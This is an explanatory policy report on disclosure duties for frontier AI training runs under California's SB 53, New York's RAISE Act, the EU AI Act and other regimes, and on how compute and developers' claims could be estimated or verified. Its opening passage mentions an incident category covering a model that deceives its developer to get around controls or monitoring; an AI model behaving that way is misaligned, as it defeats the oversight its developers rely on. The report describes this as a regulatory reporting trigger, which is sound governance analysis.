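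SB 53 separately requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. That could happen during reinforcement learning, months before release, and the developer would have to report it to the state within 15 days. The visa applications would probably not have qualified, since they injured no one and apparently involved no attempt to deceive Anthropic.

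A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can be penalized for such statements in its summaries. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information each year about the incidents reported to it.

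*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a law under which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence, because they have most of the expertise. Public bodies then try to verify what the companies say. Ziosi thinks California still has to strengthen this verification, including its capacity for evaluation and the flow of information about serious incidents. Verification is especially weak for an unfinished model because the state has a summary and usually no access to what it summarizes.

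New York's RAISE Act will follow a similar model but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought its text much closer to SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold and the regular summaries on internal use. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, which is the main gain in speed over SB 53. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

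Illinois's SB 315 also borrows from California and adds a yearly independent audit. Unlike a company's own summaries, an audit can test whether the company keeps the promises in its framework. But the example run takes 190 days from the start of pretraining to release, so it could begin and end between two audits. The auditor would then be examining records of decisions that the company could no longer change.

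### The European Union's duty to notify

Europe's AI Act comes closest to requiring notice of a run at its start. It regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and has stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US state thresholds. The K2 flagship falls below this threshold, but the example run would cross it on its third day.

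Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. The second trigger can apply while a model is still being trained. According to a recital (an explanatory passage in the law's introduction), companies can know that a model will pass the threshold before they finish training it, because training takes a great deal of planning, including the allocation of computing power.

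In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission tells companies to estimate a model's total compute before the large pretraining run starts, and it treats that run as the beginning of the model's life. A company can base the estimate on its chips, as in the calculation for the example run, or on the model's design and the amount of training data. The estimate should include the compute used for some supporting work, such as generating synthetic training data, and should be accurate to within 30% in the company's best judgment.

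That 30% margin of error hardly matters for a frontier run. The example run's planned pretraining uses about 35 times the European threshold, so the developer would know it had to notify as soon as it committed to a run of roughly that size.

| When the developer commits to the run | Latest EU notice | Earliest notice under the 2024 US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| October 15 | October 29, 83 days before the start | October 15, 97 days before the start |
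| January 16 | January 30 (day 10) | April 15 (day 85) |

The European deadline moves with the decision, so a developer that changes its plans late must notify within two weeks of the change. A developer that crossed the threshold on day 3 would have to notify by day 17, even if it claimed that it hadn't known how large the run would become.

The notice contains little information about the model's dangers. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, chiefly the estimate of compute. The company can add arguments that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. Article 52 doesn't require a loss curve, test results or access to a checkpoint.

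The AI Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, and it generally excludes research, testing and development before that point. A developer that intends to sell its model in Europe must notify the Commission while the model is still in training, but one that intends to keep the model for purely internal use appears to have no such duty. In California, by contrast, internal use itself creates a duty to report.

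### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers the testing of unfinished models in more detail. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55 and show by other means that they have done so.

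Signers of the safety chapter agree to assess risks throughout the model's life. In their safety frameworks, they choose what triggers lighter tests during development, such as an amount of compute, a stage of training or a change in who can use the model. They then assess the model more fully before putting it on the market. The lighter tests can be automated, so frequent testing need not delay training much.

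A developer could, for example, promise to test the model after every 10^26 operations. The example run would reach these points on about February 18, March 19 and April 17, all during pretraining. The developer would then have a record of how the model's dangerous abilities had grown, and would find it hard to explain later why nobody had noticed a rapid improvement.

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would not automatically receive each result. Signers send the office their framework soon after completing it, with estimates of when a model will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far, which can be useful early notice. But the Model Report, the main account of a particular model's risks, is due only when the model goes on the market, and under some conditions the company can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later.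 In the example run, the office might receive the February test results on July 29, more than five months after the developer had them.

Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. Under the Code, a signer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. As in the United States, the shortest deadlines apply to damage or breaches that have already occurred.

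The AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate models itself, including through access to their internals. It is less clear whether the Commission could use these powers on a model that is months from sale. The guidelines define a model's life broadly, which supports an early request, but a company could resist one by citing the exclusion for development work.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, that is €1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

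### Britain and China

No British law requires developers to report training runs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before release with the voluntary cooperation of leading developers. Though the testing is voluntary, Levi and colleagues consider it a more established government role than the US framework provides. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they generally don't cover a model in training.

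### The duties side by side

The table covers the duties and commitments under which information goes to a government or, under the accord, to a company's board. It omits the yearly audit in Illinois, whose timing doesn't depend on a model's progress.

| Regime | Trigger | Moment of disclosure | Content | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Executive Order 14409 and August framework | Closed model that meets the government's criteria, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Access to the model | Federal agencies | None |
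| US, September accord | Signing the accord | No fixed date; monitoring covers training | Results of monitoring and audits | Committee of the company's board | None |
| US, October incident demand | Incident involving a company's model | "Immediately" | Account of the incident and the remedy | Super Intelligence Force | None stated |
| California, SB 53, internal use | Large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Summary of the assessment | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
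| California, SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Account of the incident | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As in California | 72 hours for incidents; regular summaries on internal use | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
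| EU, Article 52 | Compute above 10^25 operations, reached or expected | Within two weeks | Evidence that the model meets the condition | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| EU, Code of Practice | Signing the Code and marketing a model with systemic risk | At market launch, with some delays allowed | Model Report, including risk assessment | European AI Office | None for leaving the Code; the AI Act's fines still apply |
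| China, 2023 rules | Public service that could influence opinion | Before launch | Security assessment and registration | Cyberspace Administration of China | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

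## Can outsiders estimate how much compute a run has used so far?

Outsiders can estimate how much compute a run has used so far, but only roughly. An analyst who knows which data center a developer is using can often tell that a run is very large, but usually can't tell whether it has passed a particular legal threshold. The developer can calculate the figure far more precisely because it knows the inputs.

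### The two standard calculations

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out two methods in 2022, and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe both for companies that have to estimate their training compute under the AI Act. The hardware method starts with the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they have run, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the chips' average utilization. The example run's figures, including its total of about 3.5 × 10^26 operations at the end of pretraining, come from this formula.

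The token method starts with the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the model predicts a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The example run's total would fit a model with 10^12 active parameters and 58 trillion tokens:

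6 × 10^12 × 5.8 × 10^13 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

Partway through a run, D is the number of tokens processed so far, so this model would pass 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The estimate counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token. Using the total for such a model would overestimate its compute, perhaps many times over.

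In *Estimation*, which documents how Epoch AI fills in its database of models, the group prefers the token method when the inputs are available, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilization. It gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilization range for large runs. The evidence for any particular figure is limited, since Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models in another analysis.

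The two methods can also give different estimates even when both are applied correctly. K2's engineers discarded many branches of training after the loss jumped. The hardware method includes the compute used on those branches, but the token method leaves it out if D covers only the tokens that shaped the final model.

Outsiders can rarely use the token method on an unfinished model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold both parameter counts and dataset sizes. Meta was an exception in 2025, when it published both figures for Llama 4 Behemoth during training. Epoch AI used them to estimate the model's training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 operations, and marked the estimate as preliminary because the run was still going.

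### From cooling fans to chips

Without such disclosures, an outsider has to use the hardware method, starting with the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group does this for its database of AI data centers. Analysts find a site through news reports, company announcements or satellite images. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by the combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

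Outsiders can estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans, and uses specifications for hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. At a Google data center in Omaha, for example, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and Epoch's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A calculation from the water flow listed in a permit gave about 212 megawatts.

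Other documents help correct the estimate. Air quality permits list the backup generators and their capacity, because diesel generators pollute. Companies sometimes announce a site's power or number of chips. MISO, a US grid operator, has reported large new demands for electricity, many from data centers. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

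Analysts then convert the power estimate into a number of chips. If the example run used Nvidia's H100 chips, each chip would need about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 100,000 of them would need about 145 megawatts. Epoch AI reckons that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so an analyst could easily estimate anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000 chips at this site. The error may be larger for unfamiliar buildings, because Epoch AI checked its cooling model partly against data it had also used to adjust the model. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

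Analysts can learn a lot about a data center without its owner's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on November 6, 2026, follows a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia building by building. The analysts judged that a building was operating when its cooling fans appeared to be spinning, and also looked for water vapor above the towers and cars parked outside. For a building not yet running, they used a local government notice about its completion and allowed three more months for installing servers.

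Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports an estimate that the site had 170 megawatts of computing equipment and the capacity of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the usual error applies, the true power could well be between about 121 and 238 megawatts.

Uncertainty about which chips a site uses is another source of error. The estimate for Horinger works out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, because the site uses Huawei's less efficient Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents from 237 megawatts, or about 840 per megawatt. An analyst who knew the exact power but confused these two kinds of hardware would misjudge the computing capacity by a factor of nearly two.

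Satellite images are also infrequent compared with the length of a run. At Horinger, one building did not look fully operational on March 5, 2026, but did on May 12. The example run could complete two thirds of its pretraining in those 68 days. Epoch AI's database is also missing many sites. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has its own model based partly on satellite images, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, it sells this to companies rather than publishing it.

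### How wide the range becomes

Suppose an analyst tries to estimate how much compute the example run has used by day 60, March 21. The true figure is 2.1 × 10^26 operations. The analyst knows the site and the type of chip but has no information from the developer. Each row of the table adds one more unknown to those above it.

| What the analyst doesn't know | Plausible values | Estimated compute so far | High estimate divided by low |
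|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the site's chips used for the run, and their utilization | 30% to 100% of chips; 30% to 50% utilization | 4.7 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^26 | 5.6 |
| When the run began | 30 to 90 days ago | 2.3 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^26 | 17 |
| Number of chips at the site | 71,000 to 140,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 to 5.4 × 10^26 | 33 |

These are the extremes, and the actual error will usually be much smaller than the last row suggests, because the analyst is unlikely to guess too low on every input or too high on every input. But even when the start date and the number of chips are known, the range includes 10^26, the threshold in California and New York. If a run was under way at all, the analyst could be fairly confident that it had passed Europe's threshold of 10^25.

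Estimates also depend on the peak speed assumed for each chip, which varies with number precision. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion with less precise 8-bit ones. Epoch AI assumes that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers, and the European Commission tells companies to count all operations equally, whatever the precision. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could therefore almost double its counted compute without adding any chips, and outside observers of the site would not notice.

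A company's chief executive may reveal when a run starts, as Anthropic's did for its next model. The share of chips used for the run is usually harder to find out, and it has the largest effect in the first row of the table.

### Why electricity use doesn't identify a run

Satellite images mostly show how much power a site could use. A utility company knows how much the site actually uses, but a monthly total would not show how much of that went to a training run, because chips also use electricity when they answer users' questions or run small experiments.

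A busy site that a frontier developer is known to use may contain no frontier run, because developers also use their computing power for other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between serving users and research and development in 2025. Final training runs were a minority of the research and development share in 2024.

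A single large run is also hard to distinguish from several smaller ones. If the developer of the example run divided its 100,000 chips equally among four models, the site would use about as much power as before, but after 100 days each model would have had only 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below 10^26. A developer can also spread one run over several sites, so an estimate based on any one site would be too low.

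Outsiders may not even know who is using a particular data center. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, but they divide it among frontier models, cloud customers and other internal uses. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

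Estimates of a whole company's compute are too imprecise to show how much a single run has used. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 between 1.25 million and 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The difference between those figures is about nine times the size of the example run's cluster, assuming it uses H100s, so the company could start or stop such a run without visibly changing the estimate. An outsider who wants better figures needs help from the developer, its cloud provider or the utility.

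### What should count as training compute?

Even a developer with perfect records has to decide which operations to count. California's law and Commerce's 2024 proposal both include reinforcement learning, and California's also covers any "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Neither specifies in detail which supporting work around a run counts. The European guidelines do, and they generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

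Reinforcement learning can add a lot of compute. If all the chips in the example run kept working at the same rate during the 60 days of post-training, they would add 2.1 × 10^26 operations and bring the total to about 5.5 × 10^26. With only a fifth of the chips, the total would be about 3.9 × 10^26. The token method needs adjusting for reinforcement learning because the model generates attempts before it is trained on them. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, including for attempts that the software then discards.

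The guidelines treat synthetic data, which is training data written by an AI model, similarly. If the data isn't publicly available, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including any samples it discarded. Suppose that a tenth of the example run's 58 trillion tokens were synthetic, that a model of the same size wrote them, and that the developer kept one token in ten. Generating the data would have taken about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is a third as much as pretraining itself and more than the guidelines' 30% margin of error. An analyst watching the run would miss any of this work done earlier at another site, and that might be much of it.

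The guidelines exclude compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, test the model, or train auxiliary models that score its answers. They also exclude research that helps only because staff learn from it, including exploratory projects and failed experiments. It is less clear whether they exclude discarded branches of the main run, which used compute to train the model even though nothing from them remains in its parameters.

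The most consequential exclusion is for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model. The developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the parent. Suppose the finished example model generates two trillion tokens, and the developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on them. Generating the tokens takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, and training the smaller model takes about 1.2 × 10^24. The total is roughly half the European threshold, although the smaller model has learned some of the skills of a parent trained with 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

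There is a practical argument for this rule. If a frontier model's compute counted in full toward every small model distilled from it, each small model would face the same duties as the frontier model, and regulators would receive many notices about fairly weak models. But the rule also means that a model's official compute can be a poor guide to how much computing went into producing its abilities.

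### How many models exceed the thresholds?

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated had used more than 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but couldn't rule out. Only two had numerical estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). The Claude figure was speculative. Epoch AI inferred it from the likely size of an earlier model and thought the true number was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Even after the model's release, outsiders didn't know whether it had passed the 10^26 threshold that California was about to adopt.

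For models with so little information, analysts sometimes estimate compute from benchmark scores. They fit a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known and read off the compute that would match the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method needs a model that outsiders can test, and Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models, which spend extra compute on each answer. Epoch AI's *AI Models* says the group generally adds major models to its database within two weeks of release, so these figures are more useful for checking a developer's past reports than for following a current run.

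The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is almost certainly much higher now. Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Yet in a September 2026 summary, it still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also reported in that summary that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

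Secrecy probably explains much of the missing growth. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2 has the capacity of more than a million H100s. If the whole site were used for one run at 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers, the run would pass 10^26 operations in less than two days. But companies may also have chosen to use their chips differently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes developers using large amounts of compute on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a long run.

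### Is compute a good sign of danger?

The best argument for using compute as a threshold is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Models trained with more compute also tend to do better on benchmarks. And compute is a single number that a regulator can at least partly check against chips and electricity. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists "external verifiability" among the considerations that SB 53 sets out for deciding which models and developers the law should cover. A threshold based on dangerous skills would be closer to what governments care about, but much harder for outsiders to verify.

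However, developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 operations, the scores suggested 4.6 × 10^24, more than four times the actual compute. Grok 4 is an example of the opposite. Transformer reports that its pretraining used more data than any earlier model's, but that assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

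A model's general ability is also different from how dangerous it is. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in their knowledge of biology or hacking, depending on their training data. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable measure for now.

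These objections matter less if compute only determines which developers have to report. Developers of harmless models above the threshold would have to do some paperwork, and regulators could lower the threshold if smaller models became dangerous. The objections are much more serious for anyone who hopes to use compute to warn of dangerous capabilities during a run. OpenAI found Astra's unusual cybersecurity skills during reinforcement learning. If the example run used a fifth of its chips for post-training, its total compute would rise by only 12% during that stage, far too little for an outside estimate to detect.

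## How could a developer's account of an ongoing run be checked?

The EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that none of them had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

Suppose that on day 60 of the example run, the developer makes three claims to a regulator: the run has used 2.1 × 10^26 operations, it is 60% of the way through pretraining with the loss about where the developer expected, and no other large run is under way. Each claim needs different evidence. Records of chip use could confirm the run's size, and a checkpoint could show how well the model performs, but neither could replace the other. The third claim is the hardest to check because it concerns every chip the developer could be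 using, including any the regulator doesn't know about.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes two ways a developer could carry out an undeclared run. It could do the work in a known data center without declaring it, or use chips in a place that nobody is watching. The paper is mainly about agreements between rival states, which might put great effort into hiding a violation. Regulating a domestic company is easier because the regulator can demand records and punish lies.

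The table lists the main methods, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Method | Claims it helps to check | Status in late 2026 | What the checker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statements, with penalties for lying | All three | Usable now | Only what the developer writes |
| Records of cloud providers and chip suppliers | Size; partly, other runs | Usable now | Customers, chip numbers and hours of use |
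| Hashes (digital fingerprints) of checkpoints and logs | Progress, once someone tests the files | Usable now | Almost nothing until the developer opens the files |
| Recomputing sampled parts of the run | Size and progress | Tested only on fairly small models | The model, data and settings, unless a neutral facility does the work |
| Secure records kept by the chips | All three | Needs new hardware or firmware | Which chips took part in which run |
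| Inspectors reading job schedulers on site | Size; other runs at that site | Technically possible now, but still a proposal | Names and sizes of projects, and the layout of the site |

### Signed statements and business records

The simplest check is to require an executive to certify the figures, because someone who could be fined or prosecuted for a false statement has a strong reason to report accurately. California's SB 53 already penalizes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although a wrong compute total might not count as one.

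The threat of a penalty deters lying only if lies are likely to be discovered. Baker and colleagues therefore include whistleblower programs and staff interviews among their six main layers of verification. Both need little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company.

A regulator can compare the developer's statement with business records. Cloud providers already record which chips a customer uses, how many, for how long and with what network connections, because they need these records for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates the records as usable now.

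In the example run, the provider's records on day 60 would show 100,000 chips working for 60 days. At full speed, the chips would have performed 5.2 × 10^26 operations, so at the typical utilization of 30% to 50% they performed between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^26. The developer's figure falls within this range, all of which is above the 10^26 threshold. An outside analyst without these records could not have told whether the run had passed that threshold.

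A provider sees only its own machines, so its records are incomplete if the developer also uses other providers or owns data centers. For chips the developer owns, the regulator has only the upper limit set by the supplier's delivery records.

Providers can also estimate what kind of work a customer is doing. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using indicators such as power use and network traffic. That result comes from customers who weren't trying to disguise their work.

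### Fingerprints of checkpoints and logs

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same hash. A developer could hash every checkpoint it saves and send the regulator the hash the same day. If the regulator later asked for the checkpoint from March 21, the developer would have to produce a file that matched the hash it sent that day.

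The method needs little storage. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for all of the roughly 1,800 checkpoints from the K2 flagship's pretraining would have fitted in less than 60 kilobytes. Developers can also use hashes to protect their logs. If each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can remove or rewrite an old entry without changing all the hashes after it.

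However, Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *ReplayAudit* (2026) that hashing doesn't make the original record true. If a developer logs a false loss, the regulator gets a reliable date for it, but the figure is still false. Someone has to test the checkpoint to find out how far the model has progressed.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, might allow such a test without exposing the model. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a fixed set of parameters and proves that they reach a claimed score on a given set of texts. The regulator could in principle confirm the loss on day 60 without receiving the checkpoint.

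*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the computation needed to prove a checkpoint's score doesn't depend on how many training steps came before it. Proving that the developer carried out every step correctly takes much more computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that takes just under a second per step for a model with ten million parameters, and a model that fits the example run would have at least 100,000 times as many. A proof of the score can help check the developer's account of the run's progress, but not its size, because it doesn't show how much compute went into the checkpoint.

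### Recomputing parts of the run

A checker who wants evidence that the training really happened can repeat some of it. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name "proof of learning", as a way for developers to show that they had trained a disputed model. It works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, the settings and the exact order of the data.
2. The checker chooses a checkpoint W_i and a later one, W_(i+k), which is k steps further on.
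3. Starting from W_i, the checker repeats those k steps with the same data and gets its own result, W′_(i+k).
4. The checker accepts the segment if the distance between W_(i+k) and W′_(i+k) is below a small tolerance ε.

The tolerance is necessary because identical training steps can give slightly different results on real hardware. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) notes a serious weakness in the original method. Later researchers showed that a dishonest developer could produce records that passed the check for less than the cost of honest training.

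In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed the related question of which data produced a given model, and called any method that answers it a "proof of training data". One of their tests relies on a model predicting text unusually well for a short time after training on it. If the log lists certain documents just before a checkpoint, the checkpoint should predict those documents unusually well. In experiments, their checks caught all the attacks on proof of learning that were known at the time.

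But the protocol assumes that the developer knows the data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own data during training, so *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) concludes that the protocol doesn't apply there. This is a significant gap for mid-run visibility, because OpenAI discovered Astra's unusual cybersecurity skills during reinforcement learning.

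Recent work has made recomputation more practical. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and got bit-for-bit identical results. If that worked on a frontier run, a checker could require an exact match. But they were fine-tuning models that had already been trained, and they updated only a small set of added parameters. Their auditor also needed access to the model, the checkpoints and the data.

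Liu and Sharma tested a system that keeps a signed record of every pretraining step and repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, while training continues. In their main tests, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. A 19% increase would be a heavy burden on a frontier run, adding 19 days of pretraining in the example. The largest model they tested had two billion parameters, and the example run's model would have at least 500 times as many.

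Nguyen and colleagues' method would be impractical at this scale because the checker trains its own reference model. In their tests, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, even on networks with at most 500,000 parameters. The spot checks themselves took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

Most of these methods check a run after it has ended. *PoTS* (2025) instead has an auditor repeat individual steps during training to catch hidden tampering as early as possible. A government that wants to know about a run in progress would also need checks made during training.

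The computing needed to check a frontier run depends heavily on how often the developer saves checkpoints. Suppose the developer of the example run saves 1,800 checkpoints over 100 days of pretraining, the same number the K2 Team saved during its own pretraining. Pretraining uses ten million chip-days, so repeating one segment, the work between two neighboring checkpoints, takes about 5,600 chip-days. A government facility with 1,000 similar chips would need five or six days to repeat each segment and eight weeks to repeat ten. If a tenth of the segments were false, ten random ones would include a false one only 65% of the time.

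Shorter segments would be faster to repeat, but the developer would have to save more checkpoints. Each checkpoint would take up at least two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

### How chips could keep their own records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combined hashes, recomputation and physical inspections into a single scheme. The title refers to Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. Much of the later research works on parts of this design, which has six steps:

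1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each advanced AI chip, starting at the few factories that can make them.
2. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage and keeps a hash of the copy.
3. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of every run, which contains the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints. It gives inspectors hashes of the transcript, but not the transcript itself.
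4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read its stored hashes, either in the data center or at a neutral site.
5. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that it came from. It loads the transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.
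6. The trusted cluster repeats parts of the run to check the transcript, and then tests whether the run followed the rules. The inspectors see only the results.

A copy of the parameters on a single chip can be enough to identify a run. Each chip holds millions or billions of parameters, and their exact values depend on the training settings and all the data processed up to that moment. A different run would be extremely unlikely to produce the same values.

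Once inspectors have an authentic transcript, they can check how large the run was, what data it used and how well the model scored on agreed tests. Shavit's calculations were mostly about finding a forbidden run within a month of its end. Inspectors could also sample chips continuously and set a lower threshold to catch a run before it finished.

Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of finding a run of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would require about 232 inspectors.

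The scheme requires proof that a transcript is the true history of a run and not a convincing substitute, a problem that Shavit left open. This is harder than ordinary proof of learning because the developer knows the real history and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. The chips would also have to distinguish training from other large computing jobs, such as climate modeling.

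AI chips do not yet keep such records in a form that a suspicious government could trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips that save hashes of the model would take one to five years to develop. Ansari reports a longer schedule for chips that securely count their own operations, with 18 months to four years of development and another four years before enough are in use. H100 chips already have counters for operations and memory use, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering.

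Baker and colleagues also doubt that the security features of current chips would hold up against a determined state. These features are more useful when the developer cooperates. Some chips support "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. UK AISI has piloted this with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. A government could use it to test a checkpoint without taking a copy of the checkpoint or revealing the test questions.

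Separate devices attached to the chips could also help check a developer's account. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that could certify how much compute and data a run uses and how many parameters the model has. A data center could then release a short statement that outsiders could verify, while keeping everything else secret. Outsiders would learn nothing this way about data centers without the devices.

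### What an inspector could read on site

Large clusters use a job scheduler, a program that assigns chips to tasks. Its records list which jobs are running, how many chips each one has and when it started. On day 60 of the example run, an inspector should find one job that has occupied about 100,000 chips since January 20, apart from interruptions for failed hardware. The inspector could also see whether any other job is unexpectedly large.

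Checking a developer's account against its records on site requires permission to enter and someone who can interpret the records, but no new technology. In the United States, section 705 of the Defense Production Act could provide that permission. An evaluator embedded with the developer could read the same records without a special visit.

Besides the size of one run, the scheduler shows the names of other experiments and the number of chips assigned to each, from which a competitor could learn what the company considers promising. Shavit suggested taking chips to a neutral site partly because security-conscious developers might not want inspectors in their data centers. Inspectors at a neutral site, however, wouldn't see the scheduler.

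The developer controls the scheduler, so inspectors need an independent record to compare with the scheduler's records, such as a count of the machines or their power use.

### Is another large run under way?

Random sampling is a surprisingly efficient way to look for a hidden run. Suppose a company has two million chips, which is within Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025 if each chip is equivalent to an H100. A hidden run uses 100,000 of them, or 5%. If an inspector picks one chip at random, there is a 95% chance that it has nothing to do with the run. The probability that 100 random chips include at least one from the run is:

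P = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

The number of inspections needed depends on the run's share of the chips and hardly at all on the size of the fleet.

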